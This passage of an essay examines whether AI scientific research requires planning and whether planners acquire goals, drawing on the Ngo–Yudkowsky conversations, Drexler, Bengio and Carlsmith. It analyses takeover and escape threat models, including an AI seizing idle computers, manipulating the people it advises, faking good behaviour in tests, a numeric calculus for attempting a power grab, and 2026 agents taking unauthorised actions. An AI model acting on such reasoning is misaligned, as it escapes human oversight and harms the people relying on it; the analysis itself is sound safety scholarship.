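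Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that this evidence came from a few persuasive examples in one model that outsiders can't examine. They used a simpler method on 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's internal values between first lines ending in words like "sick" and those ending in words like "pain". Then they added this difference at a single point near the end of a first line, to make the model rhyme with "pain" instead of "sick".

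In most models, steering towards a new rhyme produced that rhyme about as often as the model normally produced a correct one. For example, one model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

A simpler explanation of this result is that the researchers may have changed the model's record of how the first line ended, and the model may have looked for a rhyme only when it needed one. Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the middle of the second line leads up to the rhyme. They took second lines the models had written, removed the last word, and asked the same model to complete them without seeing the first line. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would explain, so the words before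 the rhyme must have made it more likely.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026), another study of rhyming couplets, makes a similar distinction. If researchers can read a coming rhyme from a model's internal values, the paper calls what they have found only "planning-compatible". To show that the model uses that information, they must replace those values with ones from a run with a different target rhyme and see whether the output changes to match.

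The rhyme results fit Ngo's example well. The model represents a few candidate rhymes several words in advance, then writes words that lead to one of them. Working back from a desired ending is a basic part of planning. But the experiments don't show that the model predicts how good each possible line would be and picks the best. It may favour "rabbit" just because the first line mentions a carrot. Writing the poem is therefore somewhere between habit and consequentialist planning in the strict sense.

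Nobody trained these models specifically to choose rhymes in advance. They learned from poems by people who often do, and a model that guesses the rhyme early can better predict the words before it. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a system trained to predict the work of people who plan may learn to do some planning itself. But a couplet takes only a few seconds to write, so this is weak evidence about whether models would also learn to plan research that takes months.

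### Scoring what was said in 2021

In a conversation with Ngo on 4 October 2021, Yudkowsky imagined a headline that GPT-4 had started writing reasonable science papers "that are actually correct", and said he was "pretty sure that exact thing doesn't happen". He was right about GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and didn't do this.

He also considered GPT-5, which he assumed would have the same architecture as GPT-3 but more layers and more training. His answer was "still largely 'nope'". But OpenAI also trained the GPT-5 it released in August 2025 to reason at length before answering. It did this with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. So nobody has tested his forecast as he stated it.

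He deserves some credit for expecting the method to change. In September, he had told Ngo that adding layers alone probably wouldn't lead to AGI. One of his reasons was that people could make MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program, search more deeply, but had no similar setting for GPT-3. Developers have since given language models something like this setting.

Yudkowsky then considered whether people might find any way to get science papers out of shallow methods within five years. He pictured a scientist made of 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute and called this "an imaginable surprise", but immediately added that imagining a surprise is very different from not being surprised by it. So if shallow science has arrived, his expectation was wrong and he should get no credit for foreseeing it. We can't yet say whether it has, because nobody has established how shallow the best current systems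 are.

Ngo's clearest forecast that day was that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". He expected mathematics to need new techniques, but thought the change from Go to mathematics would be smaller than the change from chess to Go. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go, and said he would be astonished if it turned out to be harder than developing nanotechnology. Five years later, AI has gone much further in mathematics than in nanotechnology, as both expected. Ngo was also right that mathematics would need new techniques. It is still unclear whether AI does this mathematics shallowly, which was the distinctive part of his forecast.

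They disagreed more sharply about whether narrow AI would become better at scientific research than people of low intelligence. Ngo expected this to happen before AGI arrives. Yudkowsky suspected that a system trained by current methods, without much general intelligence, would never manage it, which Ngo called "a strong prediction". Yudkowsky's prediction now looks wrong if today's research agents lack general intelligence, since they can do technical work that most people can't. If they have a good deal of general intelligence, it may still be right. To score it fairly, the two men would have had to agree in advance on a test of general intelligence separate from success at research.

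Ngo and Yudkowsky generally had trouble agreeing on tests. Ngo noticed that Yudkowsky wouldn't be impressed by an AI whose papers passed peer review, because he didn't trust the reviewers. Yudkowsky recalled that three MIT students had already fooled scientific journals with computer-generated papers. He would count a paper only if it was correct, which often takes much longer to find out.

In the first Ngo and Yudkowsky conversation, Ngo found it reassuring that GPT-3 could do some reasoning after learning only to predict text. He said he would have been "significantly less optimistic" that capable AI could have few goals if language models had first needed reinforcement learning in complex environments. Models like GPT-3 still support his original point. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning for models that reason through hard problems, so this evidence applies less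 well to the systems that do research today.

### Who plans the research that AI does

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how much a system can find with very little foresight. A person gives it a problem, a starting program and a way to score solutions. Language models suggest changes to the program, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. After many rounds, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 49 using the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

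AlphaEvolve uses what Donald Campbell called variation and selection, with language models as an unusually good source of variations. People chose the question and designed the procedure, which selects programs by their actual scores, so no part of it has to predict how a change will turn out. The language models may still do some planning when they suggest a change. Google had trained them for general use, and AlphaEvolve's persistence comes from the procedure around them, so they don't need to be trained to pursue long projects. This approach works only where a computer can score attempts quickly, and it would be much less useful if each attempt took a month in a laboratory.

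AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, relies more on looking ahead. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. It combines a trained network with a search like AlphaZero's and learned by reinforcement on a great many problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems. The organisers chose the problems and people translated them into Lean, but AlphaProof found the steps of each proof.

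AlphaProof fits Ngo's forecast that the techniques for mathematics would resemble those for Go. It also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a theorem prover would need an outer search to direct it. AlphaProof used its network and search together, so its success doesn't show whether the network could have solved the problems alone. The contest problems also had known solutions, and none of them required an experiment or a hypothesis about the physical world.

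### What would test whether planning is necessary

If an AI system that clearly didn't plan made an important scientific discovery, this would show that the discovery, at least, doesn't require planning. We would learn less from a discovery by a system whose records show that it planned every step, which would prove that planning can lead to discoveries but not that a different system couldn't have made the same one from habit. If a system without planning failed, this wouldn't show that planning is necessary, because the cause could be too little training or a poor design.

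A system's written plan isn't reliable evidence of how it works. Maar and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers nudged language models towards a wrong answer. The models often wrote reasoning that justified that answer without mentioning the nudge. An AI scientist might likewise choose an experiment from habit and then write a sensible plan to justify it.

A better test would compare two systems that differ only in whether they can plan. Ruoss and colleagues came close when they tested AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs. One version without search plays the move its network recommends, and the other scores the position after each possible move and picks the best.

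| Program | Version | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Recommended move | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Best next position | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | With search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Recommended move | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Best next position | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | With search | 2858 | 99.6% |

Search helped both programs a great deal. Leela with search should score about 96% of the points in a match against the version that plays the recommended move. But the table also shows that such a comparison could easily exaggerate the need for search. AlphaZero's puzzle-solving rate is 39.5 percentage points lower when it plays its recommended moves than when it searches. Choosing moves by scoring the next positions, still without search, closes about two-thirds of that gap. A fair test of whether planning is necessary therefore has to give the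 system without planning the best substitute anyone can find.

The versions without a search may also look ahead internally, as Leela's network does. To disable planning completely, researchers would have to remove any internal look-ahead too, as Jenner and colleagues partly did, and then retrain the damaged system to see whether it could learn to perform the task without planning.

Suppose an AI solves 40 out of 100 unfamiliar research problems, but only 10 after researchers remove the parts that compare future results. When they instead remove other parts of the same size, it solves 38, so general damage doesn't explain the drop. They then retrain the AI that solved 10 while keeping it from planning, and check that it hasn't developed a new form of planning. If it then solves 36, it had been using planning but didn't need it. If it still solves only 12 however they retrain it, that would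 be good evidence that systems like it need planning for problems like these.

Researchers could also compare training methods. They would train two copies of the same language model on the same research projects with the same amount of computation, rewarding one for how a whole project turned out and the other for each step by itself. They could then check whether the copies choose differently in cases like that of the ecologist who could spend a week building a better instrument. Rewards for each week's progress would favour taking readings with the field kit, while rewards for the final result would favour building the instrument.

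But the copy rewarded for final results might just learn a habit of building the instrument first. Researchers could test this by varying the instrument's likely accuracy. A system with a fixed habit would always build it, while one that predicted results would stop building it once its likely accuracy fell below about 77%. The test would be most convincing with kinds of instrument absent from the system's training, because it could otherwise have learned a habit of skipping the inaccurate ones.

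Even a clear result would address only part of the disagreement between Ngo and Yudkowsky. If the copy rewarded step by step did just as well, companies might still reward whole projects, because that could be easier than deciding how much each step was worth. The first capable AI scientists would then probably plan even though the work didn't require it. Yudkowsky's claim was about which systems people are likely to build first, so it could be true even if the reader was wrong to say that science "definitely" involves planning.

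## Must a system that plans research have goals of its own?

Even if original research requires planning, the system that does the planning might have no goals of its own. A travel agent can plan a stranger's holiday without wanting to go on it. But she still has goals of her own, such as earning her fee, and an AI that could plan a research programme might likewise have acquired goals that nobody asked for.

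### A planner that only describes plans

On 8 September 2021, Ngo described a hypothetical planner. Someone gives it a situation and a goal, and it outputs a plan that leads from one to the other. Nobody has to be in that situation. For example, a chemist could ask how a laboratory in 1950 might have made a certain modern drug. The planner would have to predict what each step leads to, so it would be doing consequentialist planning in the strict sense. But it wouldn't choose its answer for the effect that giving it would have on the chemist or anyone else.

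Ngo first suggested a simpler idea, an AI that writes plans for people to look at but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky asked why this would be safe. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. The hypothetical planner is a better proposal because it differs from a goal-directed system in how it selects its answers as well as in who acts on them.

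Yudkowsky accepted that the idea of such a planner was coherent. He thought it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", because it wouldn't be trying to steer our universe. But he doubted that training would produce one. Developers could reward an AI for good plans in imaginary situations and end up with a system that has other goals, just as natural selection favored having offspring and produced people who mostly don't try to have as many as possible. He also warned that an answer that could kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary situation might do the same to its real readers.

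Yudkowsky also replied that someone could describe the real world to the planner as if it were another imaginary situation. The planner would then output plans for the real world without any internal change. He wanted Ngo to see from this that the danger came from "the structure of planning" rather than from an inner property of caring about reality.

This is a better argument that the plans could be dangerous than that the planner would be. Even if the chemist asks about her own laboratory, the planner has no reason to resist being switched off, because that doesn't make its answer any worse. A goal-directed system may have such a reason, and it may act without being asked anything.

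Soares raised an objection that he expected from some listeners but did not hold himself. They would say that the planner describes plans that would work if somebody executed them, while the frightening kind of system executes its plans itself. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening kind. The extra line would feed in the current situation, carry out the first step of the plan, and repeat.

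A navigation program is also a short step from steering a car, but it can't cause a crash while it only displays a map. The missing line of code is a real barrier for a laboratory determined not to write it, but it offers little protection if hundreds of groups have the planner and one of them is reckless. So this reply depends on Yudkowsky's view of how soon dangerous AI would spread, and has little bearing on what the planner itself would be like.

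### Internal and external steps

A commenter on the published log raised a different difficulty, about how the planner finds its plan. The commenter argued that if a nanomachine design takes new insights to create, the only way to get it is to build something like an agent that is trying to create it. This agent would have to choose what to do next, such as rereading a journal article or thinking through a possibility. It would need plans for finding the plan, and instrumental subgoals such as learning more about boron chemistry. It would probably also have to monitor its own thinking to get better at choosing subgoals.

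The commenter called all of these steps internal. Seizing more computers to understand boron chemistry better would be an external step. An AI that took only internal steps would not be a worry in this respect, but the commenter didn't know of anyone who could build a powerful AI that was certain to take only those steps. This is a problem for Ngo's proposal because the planner runs on a real computer, even if the finished plan is about an imaginary laboratory.

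The commenter distinguished this danger from a booby trap, a plan that looks like a nanomachine design but does something else when people build it. People might catch a booby trap by studying the plan, but that wouldn't help if the AI had already broken out while it was working. Another commenter was more worried about people asking for the wrong thing. Someone might ask for a cheap fusion reactor and get one, without having thought to ask whether the design would also make it easy to build bombs. This could happen even with a planner that had no aims.

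A system does not have to be agent-like to produce new insights. AlphaEvolve, for example, used repeated variation and selection to find a new way to multiply matrices. It is more plausible that nanotechnology requires an agent-like system, because trials are slow and a researcher has to choose which of many lines of thought to pursue next.

Chess programs suggest that a system can take internal steps without going on to take external ones. Many of them select which lines of play to examine more deeply, an internal step chosen for its expected usefulness, but they don't try to take over other computers to examine more. Their search covers only moves on the board, and they have no representation of the machine they run on and no way to acquire another.

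An AI that plans research may have none of these protections. It has to know about laboratories, suppliers, budgets and equipment, which can include computer clusters. Suppose it estimates that rereading a paper would raise its chance of solving the problem from 30% to 33%, and that seizing a thousand idle computers would raise it to 50%. If it ranks steps only by this probability, it will prefer to seize the computers. Its developers could remove the option, make the ranking penalize theft, or train the AI never to consider such steps. So whether internal steps lead to external ones depends on what the system knows, what it can reach and what its ranking leaves out, not only on whether it plans.

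Much research also requires steps outside the computer, such as ordering boron and booking a microscope. An AI that runs a laboratory will take these steps itself, so its developers need to distinguish permitted steps from forbidden ones. This is harder than forbidding every step outside the computer.

In 2026, AI agents given bounded test tasks by their developers took unauthorised actions outside those tasks. These incidents are evidence that giving an agent a bounded task doesn't stop it from acting outside that task, much as the commenter had feared. They aren't evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own, because an agent whose only goal is to complete its task can still have a reason to go outside it. They are also weak evidence about planners without tools or network access, since developers had built these agents to act.

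Yudkowsky suggested ways to limit how far a system's plans could reach. One was to cap the AI's "attention window", meaning how much of the past it can take into account, and raise the cap slowly, no further than the task needed. He didn't think combining such tactics would make the AI safe. The AI could get around the cap if its data contained traces of earlier events. A scientist's notebook is full of such traces, and an AI with a short memory would need a notebook to run a month-long experiment.

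### Ninety-nine per cent on the problem

Ngo suggested that developers might influence how an AI divides its effort if it is only somewhat better than people at planning and research. Perhaps training could get such a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. He didn't claim that the AI would recognise these as separate activities. He said that people don't regard moving and thinking as fundamentally different kinds of action either, yet evolution left a considerable split between them inside us.

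One way to limit an AI's influence on the people who read its plan might be to let it output only a short outline, which gives it far fewer chances to influence them than a long, detailed document would. Ngo thought that any plan would have a part that helps the person who carries it out and a part that works against them. He doubted that anyone could separate the two completely, but one might be much larger than the other.

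Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good. He said the distinction Ngo saw as sharp needn't be sharp in the AI. In his example of an imaginary time machine that produces paperclips, making paperclips and deceiving the people next to the machine would both be physical outputs that lead to paperclips.

He also said that a system that designs nanomachines is lethal if it spends even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that the fraction would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought. Some arithmetic supports him. If a project takes as much thinking as a hundred people do in a year, 1% of it is a full year of one person's thinking, which is plenty of time to plan how to kill them.

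A percentage is therefore the wrong target, though Yudkowsky had used a similar division himself three days earlier. He said the first usable alignment method would look like 98% not thinking about dangerous topics that the task doesn't need, and 2% thinking about the one dangerous topic it does need without coming up with a strategy that kills people. Both men hoped to keep most dangerous thoughts from arising, but Yudkowsky didn't expect the first training methods to achieve this.

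Ngo had another reason to think that a system could be good at research without pursuing goals. He thought that people pursue goals because of emotions and reward signals left over from evolution, and that without these we would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He also noted how much people's goals, styles of reasoning and moral rules depend on the culture they grow up in. He argued that an early AI could be better than people at research and still be far from pursuing results alone.

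Yudkowsky replied that human quirks are a poor guide to AI, and that they begin to fade in the most able people anyway. John von Neumann, for example, applied his intelligence to more than mathematics and science. He had opinions about politics and helped develop the theory of utility. However, one man is weak evidence, and having political opinions is very different from seeking power.

### Dividing the work into services

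Drexler, the engineer whose book *Nanosystems* gave Yudkowsky his picture of nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that we should think of advanced AI as a growing collection of services and not as a single mind. Each service performs a task with limited time and resources. One of the tasks is developing new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything without containing an all-purpose agent. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would still be agents, but they would be products with limited jobs.

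Drexler's favourite example of a service that isn't an agent is translation, as he explained in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk he gave in 2018, a year before the report. A translation program takes in one string of characters and puts out another. More knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives would improve its translations, and it could eventually have more of that knowledge than anyone alive while still only turning one string into another. So even extensive knowledge of people doesn't by itself give a system plans for them.

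Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because she can solve hard problems. In principle, the expert could still solve those problems if she lost the ability to learn. Developers can therefore train a system in one place and use a fixed copy in another. An AI that plans an experiment doesn't have to be changed by the result.

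For large decisions, he expected planning systems to offer options to the people in charge. He deliberately chose a difficult example, a military commander weighing the effect on the enemy against civilian deaths and international opinion. She wants to see several good plans that make different trade-offs, rather than have a machine guess which trade-off she would accept. Because strategy unfolds slowly, she has time to choose.

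A laboratory could choose experiments in the same way. One service might list possible experiments, another might predict their results under each rival hypothesis, and a third might estimate their costs. An ordinary program could then calculate the expected information gain of each experiment, and a scientist would choose. If the best option was to spend a week building an instrument, some service would have to look two weeks ahead to find that out. But it could do so to answer a question, without having any goal of its own about what the scientist decided.

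Advisers can still have a motive to manipulate their clients. Drexler grants that a system optimised for results will tend to influence its clients' decisions, but argues that it won't if developers optimise it for results given that the client has already taken a certain action. Suppose, for example, that an adviser's plan has an 80% chance of success if the client follows it, while the client's own plan has a 30% chance. The client has a 50% chance of accepting the adviser's plan if it is described plainly and a 90% chance if the description is exaggerated. Exaggerating raises the overall chance of success from 55% to 75%, but doesn't change the 80% chance of success given that the client follows the adviser's plan, so only an adviser optimised for the overall chance has a reason to exaggerate.

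If developers score the adviser on whether she succeeds in the end, the plain description earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 and the exaggerated one earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, so training would reward exaggeration. If they score it on how well the plan works when she follows it, both descriptions earn 0.8 and exaggeration gains nothing. The second method comes closer than a 99% split to what Ngo wanted, because it removes the reward for persuading her, while the split only limits the time spent on persuasion.

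Some rewards for influencing people remain. If the plan needs a funding committee's approval, manipulating the committee makes the plan work better. Drexler also concedes that competition may favour AI systems whose messages are perversely appealing, since clients may prefer an adviser that makes everything sound exciting.

People who choose among plans also have to know what each plan would do. Every plan has more effects than anyone could read through, so some system has to select which ones to mention. If a service had no information that people care about their photographs, it might propose deleting them to free up storage and list no side effects. Drexler suggested training another service to predict what people would object to. That service could check each plan before anyone saw it, but it would be least reliable for effects unlike any that people had discussed.

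By 2026, researchers had built many systems like those Drexler described. AlphaFold and the protein-design programs are services in his sense, and the Virtual Lab combined several of them. But the Virtual Lab's "specialists" were language models playing different roles, so they were less separate than Drexler had in mind. Companies have also built general-purpose agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

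The main objection is that a collection of services may act like an agent even if none of its parts does. Soares, writing about plans in general, argued that an AI that keeps revising its own plan and a team of people and AIs that revise one together can both steer events towards a narrow result. Drexler himself lists the conditions for avoiding such emergent behaviour as a subject for further study.

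Soares also explained why this kind of steering is hard to make safe. A plan that works in many circumstances has to correct for whatever gets in its way, including people who want to stop it or change its goal. We would want it to overcome every obstacle except those people. This is easier to arrange when people do the replanning, because those who might want to stop are already involved, and it becomes harder as they hand more of the replanning to machines.

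### A scientist that doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a stricter separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals to pursue in the world. One of its two parts would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities.

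Suppose the ecologist's evidence about the dying fish fits a parasite and a pollutant equally well, and someone asks whether a treatment for parasites would save the fish. The treatment has a 90% chance of working if the parasite is to blame and 10% if the pollutant is. A system that had settled on one theory would answer 90% or 10%. The Scientist AI is meant to average over both and answer 50%. Bengio and his co-authors hope this will keep it from giving dangerously overconfident answers.

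The Scientist AI could help to choose experiments without running any. A biologist could ask it how likely each experiment's possible results would be under each theory, work out which experiment should teach her the most, and then decide whether it was worth doing. Bengio and his co-authors also want to use such a system as a guard on AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and people could block the action if the estimate was too high.

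Their paper is a research plan and doesn't report a finished system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea. The robot Adam had already done something similar for yeast genes, but it also ran the experiments.

The commenter's argument about boron chemistry applies to the Scientist AI too. No real computer can consider every theory, so the system needs some way to narrow them down. If it chooses theories for their expected usefulness, it is taking internal steps towards a goal, even if the goal is only a better answer. Developers could instead train a network to produce promising theories directly. The search would then happen mostly in training, and the system would be less reliable on problems unlike those it had trained on. Nobody has yet shown that either version can do original science at the highest level without becoming goal-directed.

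Predictions can also change what they predict. If a respected system forecasts that a line of research will fail, funders may abandon it and make the forecast come true. A system trained on whether its published forecasts came true could learn to prefer self-fulfilling ones. Developers can reduce this risk by training only on data that the system's answers couldn't have affected, such as the file of collider results that Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed.

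Somebody could also put the Scientist AI in a loop. If it can estimate how likely each action is to lead to a cure, a short program can query it about a thousand actions, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. The combination would act as though it had a goal, even though the Scientist AI would have no more goals than before.

### Why tools may turn into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will be under pressure to write that short program. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a competitor who lets the AI act will be faster. Branwen also thought agents would think better, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and when to look something up should learn more from the same resources than one that accepts whatever it gets.

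The strength of the argument about speed depends on the kind of research. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to choose an experiment, and a person takes four hours to approve it. If the experiment takes an hour, approval makes each round more than four times as long. If it takes five days, like the longest of Adam's experiments, approval adds only about 3%. But if the AI also had to ask about ten unusual readings along the way, and waited four hours for each answer, the delays would add more than a third. So the pressure to remove people should be strongest in research that runs entirely on computers, and stronger for small decisions than for large ones.

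Drexler is more optimistic about large decisions. He argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and that human oversight of design work adds value as well as taking time. A drug company would presumably want to choose which diseases to work on, even if it let AI choose the next thousand molecules to test.

Branwen's argument about thinking is harder to answer, because it applies even to a system with unlimited time. But most of the choices it describes are internal steps, such as which paper to read next. Making these choices makes a system more of an agent in one sense, without giving it a reason to care what happens in the outside world. Developers could accept the pressure this argument describes and try to resist the other. They would then be relying on the boundary that the commenter said nobody knew how to guarantee.

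### When a planner would want power

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) tries to say more exactly when the ability to plan becomes dangerous. He concentrates on AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They use models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Those models also represent fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power over people would let them do, a property he calls strategic awareness.

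Ngo's hypothetical planner has only half of the second property, since it makes plans but doesn't execute them. Adam lacked the third, because a model of yeast metabolism contains nothing about power. Carlsmith suspects that a system with all three would by default have an incentive to gain power, since power helps with almost any objective. Such a system might not act on that incentive, and his argument for catastrophe also assumes that people will build such systems, find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and fail to correct them in time.

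Carlsmith returned to the subject in a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote it shortly before starting work at Anthropic and said he was speaking only for himself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will end up with a tangle of strange drives and will take over the world to satisfy them. Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, but he disagrees that a takeover follows from that.

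In his analysis, an AI's decision about whether to break its bounds depends on how content it is with its best permitted option, how much it wants what it could get with more power, how averse it is to the act itself, and how much it fears the results of failing. Suppose that carrying on as instructed is worth 0 to an AI. Seizing power would be worth 20 if it worked and −30 if it failed, and the AI's aversion to the act subtracts 5 either way. With a 99% chance of success, the attempt is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 30 − 5 = 14.5, so the AI tries. With a 50% chance, the attempt is worth −10, so the AI carries on with its work. It would try only if the chance of success were above 70%.

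Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a great many complicated preferences will likely have at least one that is open-ended, so it will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that they haven't shown that AIs will have so many different preferences. Even if AIs do, he says, one open-ended preference would be enough to make an AI take over only if it could do so with very little effort or risk. That may be true of a vastly superhuman AI, but he doubts it is true of the earlier systems that could help with alignment research.

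He takes more seriously the worry that people will give AIs long-term goals on purpose, because they want results that take years. He points out that a goal with a deadline some years away is different from wanting to shape the whole future of the universe. Some useful jobs, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, don't require long-term goals. For the rest, he thinks companies mostly want AIs that follow instructions, including instructions to pursue a distant result.

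An AI like this would plan years ahead only because it had been told to. Carlsmith compares it to a virtuous person who works tirelessly to save children's lives because virtue requires it. If told to stop, the AI would stop, because following instructions would now mean stopping. It wouldn't be trying to maximise the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime, a goal that might give it a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Similarly, someone who refuses to lie may refuse even when one lie now would save her from telling five later.

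Ngo had made a similar suggestion in 2021. He thought a mind could have obedience as its rough goal as easily as paperclips, and that training might make obedience about as strong as the human instinct to survive. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to maximise genetic fitness, which people don't have. Ngo answered that our ancestors couldn't have aimed at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith adds that today's AIs learn what people mean by helpfulness and honesty from human writing, early in their training. Knowing what honesty is doesn't make an AI honest, but it means training can build on a concept the AI already has, which evolution couldn't do with genetic fitness.

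Yudkowsky might object that an agent bound by such rules would be incoherent and so would lose out to a coherent one. Carlsmith doubts that the losses would be large. He notes that people who want to get ahead usually gain more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences mathematically consistent. But he accepts a simpler version of the objection. An AI that tries hard to make money but refuses to break the law will make less than it could, so its two motives conflict.

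This can go wrong if the AI finds a route to power that its rules don't cover, such as one that involves no lying. In the numerical example, a route that the AI didn't dislike would be worth 19.5 instead of 14.5. It can also go wrong if the AI's dislike of breaking rules is too weak. Raising that dislike from 5 to 25 would stop the AI from seizing power even when success was certain, but an AI so averse to breaking rules might refuse a lot of useful work. Carlsmith expects that developers will have to find a balance but doesn't claim to know how.

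He does think such rules can survive small errors better than long-term goals can. An AI needs only a roughly correct idea of a cat to recognise one in an unfamiliar photograph. It would need a much more exact idea to create the most catlike image possible, because it would be pushing the idea to an extreme. Refusing to seize power is more like recognising the cat, because the AI has to notice that an action is of the forbidden kind. An idea of honesty slightly different from ours might be good enough for that.

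Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly meet situations radically unlike its training, because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith replies that developers could increase an AI's abilities only while it had no opportunity to do harm, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom. This wouldn't help if the AI behaved well in the tests only to gain that freedom, a possibility that worries him a great deal. He thinks smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives might turn down power, but that people should try very hard to avoid having to rely on that.
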